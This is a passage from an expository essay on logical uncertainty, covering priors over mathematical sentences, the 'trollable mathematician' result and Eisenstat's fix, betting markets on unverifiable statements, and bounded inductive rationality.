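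No computer can carry out step 2, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski therefore approximates the probability of a sentence A in rounds. In round t, the computer draws sentences one at a time, and after each draw it spends time t looking for a contradiction. If it finds one, it discards the latest sentence. The round ends when the computer has kept either A or "not A". Every contradiction takes a finite time to find and the time limit keeps rising, so rounds with a missed contradiction become a negligible share of the total. The fraction of rounds that end with A therefore approaches A's probability.

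A wrong claim about the 10^100th digit of π may survive many early rounds. Once t is large enough for the computer to calculate the digit, the computer discards the claim every time, so the fraction of rounds the claim survives falls towards 0. The same happens to an inconsistent first-order sentence, except that nobody can compute in advance how large t must be.

The computer never finds a contradiction between H and PA. It discards H only in rounds where it has already kept a sentence that excludes H, such as "PA is consistent". Either H or "not H" could be the first sentence drawn, so the probability of H is at least μ(H) and at most 1 − μ(not H). Where it falls in that range depends on how likely the procedure is to draw sentences that imply H or rule it out. That likelihood depends on the grammar and on which sentences follow from which, with no special weight given to what the program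 actually does.

### Odds before the proof arrives

*Inductive Coherence* points out that a method could give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it found a proof, then switch to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. Demski's approximation does somewhat better. When a proof is too long to find in the time available, it treats the theorem like an unprovable sentence and bases its probability on how well it fits the evidence. The probability of a universal statement will then tend to rise as the reasoner finds true instances. Demski concedes that it need not rise to 1, however many instances there are. This is because the prior violates the Gaifman condition, as its positive probability for H shows.

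Favouring short sentences also distorts probabilities. Hahn describes a problem that Paul Christiano raised at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Suppose a reasoner learns that exactly 90 per cent of 10^100 unrelated claims, numbered from 1, are true. Each claim should then have probability 0.9. But Demski's procedure in effect tosses a fair coin for each claim it reaches until it has marked 10 per cent of all the claims false. This takes about 2 × 10^99 claims, and the rest must then be true. If the procedure reached the claims in a uniformly random order, each would have probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. But it tends to reach claims with short names first, so claim number 1 stays at about 0.5, as does any claim whose number is enormous but can be written with a short formula.

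The 10^100th digit of π has a very short description. If a reasoner that could not compute the digits learned that exactly a tenth of the first 10^101 digits were 7s, its odds on that digit might well stay almost unchanged under this prior.

A later version of the prior draws random computer programs instead of sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the procedure accepts or rejects the whole list, so an infinite set of axioms can have positive probability. *Inductive Coherence* proves that a suitable approximation to this prior learns certain patterns before it can find the proofs. For example, if a fast program prints an endless series of theorems whose shortest proofs grow extremely quickly, the probability that the approximation gives to the nth theorem at stage n still tends to 1. The approximation also learns to give equivalent sentences nearly equal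 probabilities.

These guarantees concern late stages, and each stage may take exponential time or longer. They also do not ensure that a claim about a remote digit of π gets probability 1/10. H again keeps a positive probability, which is at least 2^(−k) if some k-bit program prints only H.

### Christiano's relaxed consistency

Christiano's report *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (MIRI, 2014) proposes a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to first-order sentences and updating those probabilities on observations. The difficulty is relaxing logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner without losing useful inferences. Garrabrant and colleagues group this proposal with Hacking's and Demski's because all three require P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B.

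Hahn's account of the 2013 workshop, where Christiano was working on the same problem, describes a way to relax consistency. A mathematician with a finite memory considers only a finite set of sentences. The probabilities must add up correctly within the set, but two equivalent sentences must have the same probability only if some proof of their equivalence uses no sentences outside the set. The mathematician therefore accepts simple consequences of the axioms but can doubt a theorem whose proof needs other sentences. Many assignments satisfy these conditions, and Christiano suggested choosing the one that maximises a quantity like entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) that gives more weight to short sentences.

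When the set of sentences is small, a false statement about a digit of π can have a positive probability, which falls to 0 once the set grows to include a refutation. No set ever includes a refutation of H from PA. The workshop required a good prior to give every sentence a probability of at least 2^(−length) unless coherence forces it to 0, and a prior that met this requirement would always give H a positive probability.

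Christiano's report also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so observations can be evidence about mathematics. For example, if calculators built in different ways keep agreeing with PA, that is some evidence for PA. It is harder to see how such evidence could count against H for a reasoner that already knew what PA implied, because adding H to PA gives the same predictions about every finite calculation as adding "not H".

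### Steering a reasoner with true theorems

A reasoner that is uncertain about theorems can condition on each one when its proof arrives, just as it would condition on an observation. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that someone who controls the order of the proofs can manipulate such a reasoner without telling it anything false.

The simplest version of the argument, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, assumes that a program can compute the reasoner's probabilities P. They must respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and must not give any theorem of PA probability 0. Let x be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The manipulator, or troll, lowers it as follows:

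1. Find a theorem t for which P(t given x) is at most 1/2. There must be one. Otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every sentence that PA refutes would have one below 1/2. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by computing these probabilities, and no program can separate them.
2. Show the reasoner a proof of "x implies t". This is a theorem because t is one.
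3. The reasoner conditions on it. All the cases in which x is false remain, because a false x implies anything. The cases in which x is true remain only if t is also true, so at least half their weight disappears.

The odds of x against "not x" therefore fall by at least half. The new probabilities meet the same assumptions, so the troll can repeat the method with another theorem. The troll can raise the probability of x by applying the same method to "not x".

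Suppose x starts with probability 1/2 and each theorem either halves or doubles its odds. Ten theorems that halve the odds reduce the probability to about 0.001, and twenty that double them then raise it to about 0.999. A bookmaker working with the troll could buy from the reasoner a ticket that pays $1 if x is true for a tenth of a cent, sell it back for 99.9 cents, and start again.

Something similar happens to human mathematicians. The axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, implies that one can divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Someone who finds that incredible may trust the axiom less after seeing the proof. The troll relies on there always being another statement that the reasoner finds improbable and has not yet recognised as a consequence.

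### Why the swings need never end

If PA proves or refutes x, a reasoner that eventually sees every theorem will see the proof. The probability of x then becomes 1 or 0, and the troll can no longer change it. The reasoner never sees such a proof for H, so the troll can insert extra theorems into any list of proofs and make the probability of H swing between values near 0 and near 1 forever.

The troll can mislead a reasoner about sentences that no proof will settle, and also about sentences that can be proved or refuted, until the reasoner sees the proof or refutation. The reasoner could assign probability 0.999 to a wrong claim about the 10^100th digit of π until somebody computed the digit, and it might have to bet before then. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* focuses less on malicious teachers than on reasoners that mislead themselves, since a reasoner's own search for proofs could produce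 theorems in a misleading order. The argument shows that conditioning on theorems offers no protection if this happens, but not that it happens in ordinary proof searches.

Demski's main theorem concerns a more sophisticated reasoner, which conditions on "PA proves t" instead of on t, because he wanted it to respond to proofs in a way its earlier self would have endorsed. This reasoner accepts the local reflection axioms for PA ("if PA proves A, then A"), which imply that PA is consistent, so it gives H probability 0 from the start. The troll can still manipulate other sentences, because there are always some for which the reasoner never rules out either a proof or a refutation. Otherwise, a program could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by waiting for the reasoner to rule out one or the other for each sentence, and no program can do this.

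A participant in a discussion at MIRI suggested that the mistake was to ignore where the information came from. If someone hands you only blue balls from a pit, your conclusion about the pit should depend on whether they are choosing at random. A reasoner that expected the troll to show it evidence against x would have little reason to change its mind on seeing it. Demski had not found a good way to model this when he wrote the post.

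### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a simple way to include the source of the information. Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) presents it as a change to his own prior:

1. Choose a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive chance of being drawn.
2. Draw an endless sequence of sentences from μ, rejecting any that contradicts the earlier ones by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone.
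3. Treat the sequence as a prediction of which sentences the reasoner will learn, and in what order.
4. When the nth theorem arrives, condition on the fact that it is the nth sentence in the sequence, not just on its being true.
5. Let the probability of A be the chance that A appears anywhere in the sequence, given the sentences learned so far.

The argument about trolls no longer applies, because the reasoner conditions on more than the truth of each theorem. After n theorems, only the later draws are uncertain. If the sentences so far do not rule out A, the next draw will be A with probability at least μ(A), so the probability of A cannot fall below μ(A). For the same reason, it cannot rise above 1 − μ(not A). If x and "not x" each have a weight of 0.01, the probability of x stays between 0.01 and 0.99, however many proofs of the form "x implies t" the troll produces.

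The probability of each sentence also converges, even if no proof ever settles the sentence. Suppose μ(x) is 0.01, and choose a finite set of sentences, including x, large enough that the sentences outside it have a total weight of 0.0001. In repeated draws from μ, there is a probability of 0.01/0.0101, or about 99 per cent, that x comes up before anything outside the set. The probability of x therefore depends almost entirely on how the sentences in the set are related. There are only finitely many ways to make those sentences true or false, so after some point the theorems rule out no more of them. From then on, new theorems can hardly affect the probability of x, and choosing a larger set makes the remaining effect as small as we like.

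This argument also shows that the limit does not depend on the order in which the reasoner learns theorems. If the reasoner eventually learns every theorem of PA, the limit matches that of Demski's original procedure with PA as its axioms, because a sentence contradicts PA exactly when its negation is a theorem of PA. H therefore converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, and the theorem of Sawin and Demski still rules out a limit that is right about every Π1 sentence.

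Eisenstat's probabilities are much easier to compute than Demski's. A truth table can check for contradictions that involve only "and", "or" and "not", and one can calculate a time by which the procedure will almost certainly have drawn either A or "not A". A computer can therefore approximate any of these probabilities as closely as desired, although checking a truth table takes exponential time.

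The protection against trolls is weak for most sentences. In comments on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), a hand-drawn presentation of the result, one reader noted that the weights must sum to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given level. A troll may still be able to push the probabilities of all the others from almost 0 to almost 1 and back. If writing H in the language of arithmetic takes 1,000 symbols and each symbol halves the weight, the guaranteed minimum probability is about 2^(−1000). The swings must eventually die down, but the construction doesn't guarantee that this will happen soon enough to help someone who has to bet.

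The reasoner also never learns how its teacher selects theorems. After a long run of theorems that count against x, it still expects the next sentence to come from μ. It is certain that it will eventually learn H or "not H", although a teacher who shows it only theorems of PA will never show it either one.

Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, identifies two more drawbacks. The reasoner has no uncertainty about hard puzzles that involve only "and", "or" and "not", though people do. It also cannot give a positive probability to an infinite list of sentences, such as the axioms of PA. Appel thinks the second drawback is unavoidable if we want to know in advance how long a calculation will take, because a program that prints an endless list might print a given sentence after any length of time.

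Appel's remedy is to draw programs that check sentences instead of printing them. Each program has a time limit and accepts or rejects a proposed sequence. The reasoner drops any program that rejects the theorems seen so far and comes to rely on the rest. It could then trust a source of theorems without assigning a probability to everything the source will ever print. But Appel later pointed out that a program may eventually reject both A and "not A" as the next sentence, and the procedure must then drop it. A reasoner using this prior might therefore become nearly certain that a correct rule of logic, which had held for every theorem so far, would one day fail.

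## Bets that no finite observation settles

Giving a statement probability 0.3 usually means being willing to pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A finite calculation would show whether a ticket on a digit of π wins. Suppose instead a ticket pays $1 when H's program halts. The program never halts, so the buyer is never paid, but no event ever shows that the ticket has lost.

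Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, look for a way to bet on statements that no observation will settle. Sentences with one quantifier are fairly easy to handle. A ticket on a Σ1 sentence can pay when someone finds a number with the required property. A ticket on a Π1 sentence can pay $1 at once, which the holder must return if a counterexample appears. Under these rules a ticket on H is worth nothing and a ticket on "not H" is worth $1, because nobody will ever have to return it. A buyer and a seller might still agree on 30 cents for H if, as Hacking required of a fair bet, neither knows more than the other.

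These rules do not cover the statement "there are infinitely many primes", an example from the blog post *betting on what is un falsifiable and un verifiable*, which presents the same proposal. Finding another prime never proves the statement, and a long gap without primes never refutes it.

### Paying when someone finds a proof

PA proves that there are infinitely many primes, so a market could pay holders of a ticket on that sentence when the proof appears. But the price would then measure how likely PA is to prove the sentence, which can differ from how likely the sentence is to be true. PA proves neither H nor "not H", so both tickets are worthless and their prices should add up to $0 instead of $1. The ticket on "not H", which says that PA is consistent, could pay only if PA were inconsistent, because a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

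A logical inductor avoids this result. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes it as pricing sentences like stocks while a slow deductive process reveals more theorems. As Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh explain, the market values a trader's shares before any proof arrives, using every assignment of true or false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and fits the theorems so far. One share in H and one in "not H" together count as $1, because exactly one of them is true under each assignment. A trader may buy only what it could afford under all these assignments. The price of H therefore stays above 0 even in the limit, although someone who holds only H never receives a payout.

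Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that this market relies on a formal theory as its judge. They would like the market itself to give a reason to trust PA, ideally that traders who rely on PA make money. They also object that a logical inductor does not connect "some n has F" to its instances. This second objection is overstated, because the inductor's limiting prices are coherent and so never make F(5) more probable than "some n has F", although they do not satisfy the Gaifman condition.

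With that condition, odds on claims about infinitely many cases could be shorthand for odds on claims about finitely many. Mercier and colleagues report that in Gaifman and Snir's framework, the probabilities of finite combinations of observations determine the probability of every other sentence. But no computer can carry out this reduction for all sentences, and doing it in a market would require infinitely many bets.

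### Checking larger and larger windows

Another idea is to test a sentence each day t on only the numbers from 0 to t. A computer can calculate whether the sentence holds in this window, and a share can be worth $1 on days when it holds and nothing on other days. This works for H, because no number up to t codes a PA proof of "0 = 1".

Checking a sentence only on the numbers from 0 to t can fail when the sentence has two quantifiers. "Some x is at least as large as every y" is false, because x + 1 is always larger than x. But in the window from 0 to t, the number t is at least as large as every y, so the share is worth $1 every day. We can picture this as a grid in which the square in column x and row y is black if x is at least as large as y. The sentence is true if some column is entirely black. In the full grid, every column x is white above row x, but the window cuts off column t at row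 t, so the part inside the window is entirely black.

Letting y range further than x does not solve the problem. If x runs up to t and y runs up to t², then "some x has a square at least as large as every y" is true in every window but false over all the natural numbers. The method can also reject true sentences. "Above every number there are twin primes" fails in every window, whether or not it is true, because nothing in the window lies above t.

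### Why no payment scheme works

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no other computable scheme can succeed in general. Let v(t, A) be the value that a program gives to a share in A on day t. The scheme works if v(t, A) approaches $1 whenever A is true and 0 whenever A is false. Their lemma is that no scheme works for all Σ4 sentences or for all Π4 sentences, which have four alternating blocks of quantifiers beginning with "some" and "every" respectively. The proof runs as follows:

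1. "v(t, A) approaches $1" means that for every k there is a day T such that on every day t after T, the value is within 1/k of $1. This is a Π3 condition.
2. If the scheme worked, a sentence in the class would be true exactly when it met this condition.
3. Gödel's method gives a sentence D that is equivalent to "v(t, D) does not approach $1". D is equivalent to a Σ3 sentence, and adding an unused quantifier turns that into a Σ4 or a Π4 sentence, so the scheme has to cover it.
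4. If D is true, its value approaches $1, so D is false. If D is false, its value approaches 0, so D is true.

The last two steps are Tarski's argument that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. The same proof applies to the logarithmic scoring rule, which gives a forecaster who states probability p a score of log p if the sentence is true and log(1 − p) if it is false.

We can strengthen the lemma to show that no scheme works even for all Σ2 sentences, which have only two quantifiers. If one did, a machine could round each share's value to the nearest cent and guess "yes" when the result was above 50 cents and "no" otherwise. Its guesses would then settle on the right answer for every Σ2 sentence. The earlier sentence R, which states that the guess about R settles on "no", rules this out.

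### A game between a Verifier and a Falsifier

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore replace the daily test with a game. They adapt Hintikka's two-player game, which underlies urn models, but let each player choose a finite set of numbers instead of a single individual. The holder of a share is the Verifier, and whoever took the other side of the bet is the Falsifier.

- A share in "some n has F" is an option. The holder may exchange it for a share in a finite disjunction, such as "3 has F or 8 has F", and chooses the numbers.
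- A share in "every n has F" carries an obligation. The holder must accept in exchange a share in a finite conjunction, such as "3 has F and 8 has F", and the opponent chooses the numbers.
- Once no quantifiers remain, a calculation settles the matter, and the share pays $1 or nothing.

Choosing several numbers at once lets a player use incomplete knowledge. For example, someone who holds a share in "some n is the 10^100th digit of π" can name all the numbers from 0 to 9 and win without knowing which one is correct.

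The game gives the right answer where the windows failed. The holder of "some x is at least as large as every y" has to name some values of x first. The opponent then names a y larger than all of them and wins. With "above every number there are twin primes", the opponent first names a number N, and the holder searches for a pair above N. If there are infinitely many pairs, the holder will always find one, even if nobody ever proves it.

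### What a share in H is worth

A share in H is an option to name finitely many numbers and receive $1 if one of them codes a PA proof of "0 = 1". The holder could name every number up to 10^100, or up to a value of the Busy Beaver function, and would still receive nothing. In the nonstandard model M the program halts at step c, but c is not an ordinary number, so no holder can name it and the share never pays. Anyone who understands this will think the share is worthless, unless they expect to resell it to someone who doesn't understand it.

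The seller doesn't need a proof that PA is consistent, because a finite calculation is enough to win each game. Logical inductors based on PA keep a positive price for H because PA neither proves nor refutes H, but this game doesn't depend on what PA can prove about H.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also construct a market in which programs trade these shares and play the games. They argue that the price of a sentence approaches $1 if the Verifier has a computable strategy that beats every computable opponent, and $0 if the Falsifier has one. If the price of a winning share kept returning to 90 cents, a program could buy it each time, play the winning strategy and make unlimited profits. No program can do this, because at the market's prices the programs together hold as many shares in each sentence as in its negation, so together they win as many games as they lose. By this argument, the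 price of H approaches $0.

But this argument would imply that the prices converge to the truth for every Σ2 sentence, and we have just seen that no computable values can do that. One player always has a computable winning strategy for a sentence with two quantifiers. If "for some n, R(m, n) holds for every m" is true, the Verifier can use a program that prints a suitable n. If it is false, the Falsifier can search for an m that refutes whichever n the Verifier names.

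The argument seems to have a gap, because a player may pass while calculating a move and the rules set no deadline. The holder of a share in H can therefore refuse forever to name any numbers, in which case the seller never collects and the seller's stake stays locked in the bet.

A deadline would solve this problem for H. It would not harm holders of true Σ1 sentences, who can find a suitable number before they buy. But it could make the holder of the twin prime sentence lose even if the sentence is true, because the opponent could name an N so large that finding the next pair takes too long. For sentences with two quantifiers, a deadline that keeps losers from stalling can therefore also make rightful winners run out of time.

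### Prices that measure what people can construct

The blog post recommends reading these prices in the spirit of constructivism, a philosophy of mathematics which holds that showing something exists requires a way to construct it. The price of "some x is such that every y has R to it" is then the probability that someone in the market will construct an x that withstands every y anyone constructs. Only information that helps someone win this game counts as evidence for the sentence.

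For observations of the world, this may exclude very little. Under the Gaifman condition, any evidence that makes it more probable that a hidden program ever halts also makes it more probable that the program halts by some particular step, so it is also a reason to bet on some finite range of steps.

In arithmetic, the holder of a true and easily proved sentence may have no computable strategy that always wins. One such sentence is "for every program e there is an n such that, for every m, e halts by step n or has not halted by step m". Peano arithmetic proves it easily. If e halts, we can take n to be the step at which it does, and if e never halts, any n will do. In the game, the opponent names a program, and the holder must name a step by which the program halts if it ever does. A strategy that always succeeded would solve the halting problem, so every computable strategy loses for some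 choice of program. The opponent has no strategy that always wins either, because the sentence is true.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that their result does not determine the prices of such sentences. The post suggests that a price might depend on the order in which programs enter the market. It also says that the difficulty of finding a move should count against a sentence, but that a trader can draw on the abilities of the whole market. Drawing on the market helps when a good move is hard to find, but here no program can find one every time. A logical inductor, by contrast, eventually prices this sentence at nearly $1, because PA proves it. So the game gives a better account of what a share in H is worth, but it may price a simple theorem well below $1.

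### Paying according to someone's judgement

A market can also pay forecasters even if no one ever learns the outcome. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) pay a forecaster according to how closely their prediction matches that of a reference forecaster who has more information. The market stops at random after one of the reports, and the final prediction determines what nearly all the forecasters earn.

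This would make bets on H payable, but the odds would reflect what bettors expect later forecasters to think. If those forecasters all trust PA, the price will be near 0. If they all use a logical inductor based on PA, the price will be near whatever value the inductor converges to.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, study how a buyer can judge information when the seller knows more. In their example, an event has probability 0.1. Learning one fact raises this to 0.4, and then learning a second lowers it to 0.2. If the buyer pays according to how useful the information seems once read, the seller earns more by hiding the second fact. Their remedy lets the buyer purchase further information about each purchase, down to a fixed depth, and use everything bought in the final decision. The resulting judgement is better informed,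 but it is still not an observation of whether H is true.

Caspar Oesterheld, whose earlier theory of choice is described next, also studies questions without checkable answers. According to his MATS profile, he now works at Redwood Research on how AI models reason about questions where argument is the best way to make progress.

### Bounded inductive rationality

A reasoner may be able to choose well without assigning any odds to H. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a series of decisions, each time choosing from a finite set of options and receiving a reward between 0 and 1. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that the logical questions in such examples always have finitely checkable answers, because the reward has to arrive at a fixed time.

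In one example, the agent can choose between a sure 0.6 and the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Ordinary Bayesian theory implies only that the agent should compute the digit. Oesterheld and colleagues want to explain why an agent that cannot predict the digit better than chance should take the 0.6. They require only that the agent learn to choose well over a long sequence of decisions. They do not try to give odds for a single bet, and they think no theory could in practice give us the odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture.

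The agent estimates its reward each time it chooses. It also considers a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The theory sets two requirements:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The total reward in these tests must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

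Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a sure payment x, which varies from round to round, or the 2^t-th binary digit of π. A hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises x is always correct, so the agent must eventually stop rejecting it and estimate at least x. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 earns about 0.5 on average if the digits are unpredictable, so the estimate must also be at least 0.49. The same holds for every promise below 0.5. Because the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn these amounts, which it can do only by nearly always choosing the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure payment when x is above 0.5.

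The theory also handles a self-referential puzzle. One option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that knew its own choice would always prefer the option it didn't choose, a contradiction. But a hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 1/2 is always right, so an agent that meets the two requirements learns to choose the first option almost every time.

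Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in each round. The hypotheses bid for the right to choose, and none can bid more than its wealth. The winner pays its bid and keeps the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to an unlimited amount, so even a hypothesis that has lost all its wealth can eventually compete again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some excess is unavoidable except in trivial cases.

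*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) develops agents that consist entirely of such markets. In one design, the winner of each round pays its bid to the previous winner, then collects the reward for its own action and the next winner's bid. A program can therefore profit by preparing for a reward that arrives several rounds later, though all the earnings still come from rewards at particular steps.

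### When a choice depends on H

To apply Oesterheld and colleagues' theory to H, we can offer the agent a choice on each day t between one cent and a ticket that pays $1 if the program halts at step t. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 30 cents falls 30 cents short in every test because the ticket pays nothing. The agent can meet both of the theory's requirements by testing this hypothesis more and more rarely and otherwise taking the cent. It cannot test a hypothesis that the program will halt some day if that hypothesis promises nothing about any particular day. The agent therefore learns to refuse every bet on a particular step without forming an opinion about H.

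This theory covers only agents that try to maximize the reward from their present decision. According to the blog post, people may also care for their own sake about claims with no time limit, such as whether an asteroid will ever strike. If someone gives each year 1 per cent less weight than the one before, all the years after the first thousand carry less than 0.005 per cent of the total weight. That person can make almost any decision using only the odds for the first few thousand years.

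The probability of H, the claim that a certain program eventually halts, can matter to someone who cares equally about all times. Suppose a sacrifice now would bring a large benefit if the program ever halted. A person who gives H probability 0.3 might make the sacrifice, while a person who gives it 0 would not. The two could agree about what happens at every particular step, so no experience would ever show the first person that the sacrifice had been wasted.
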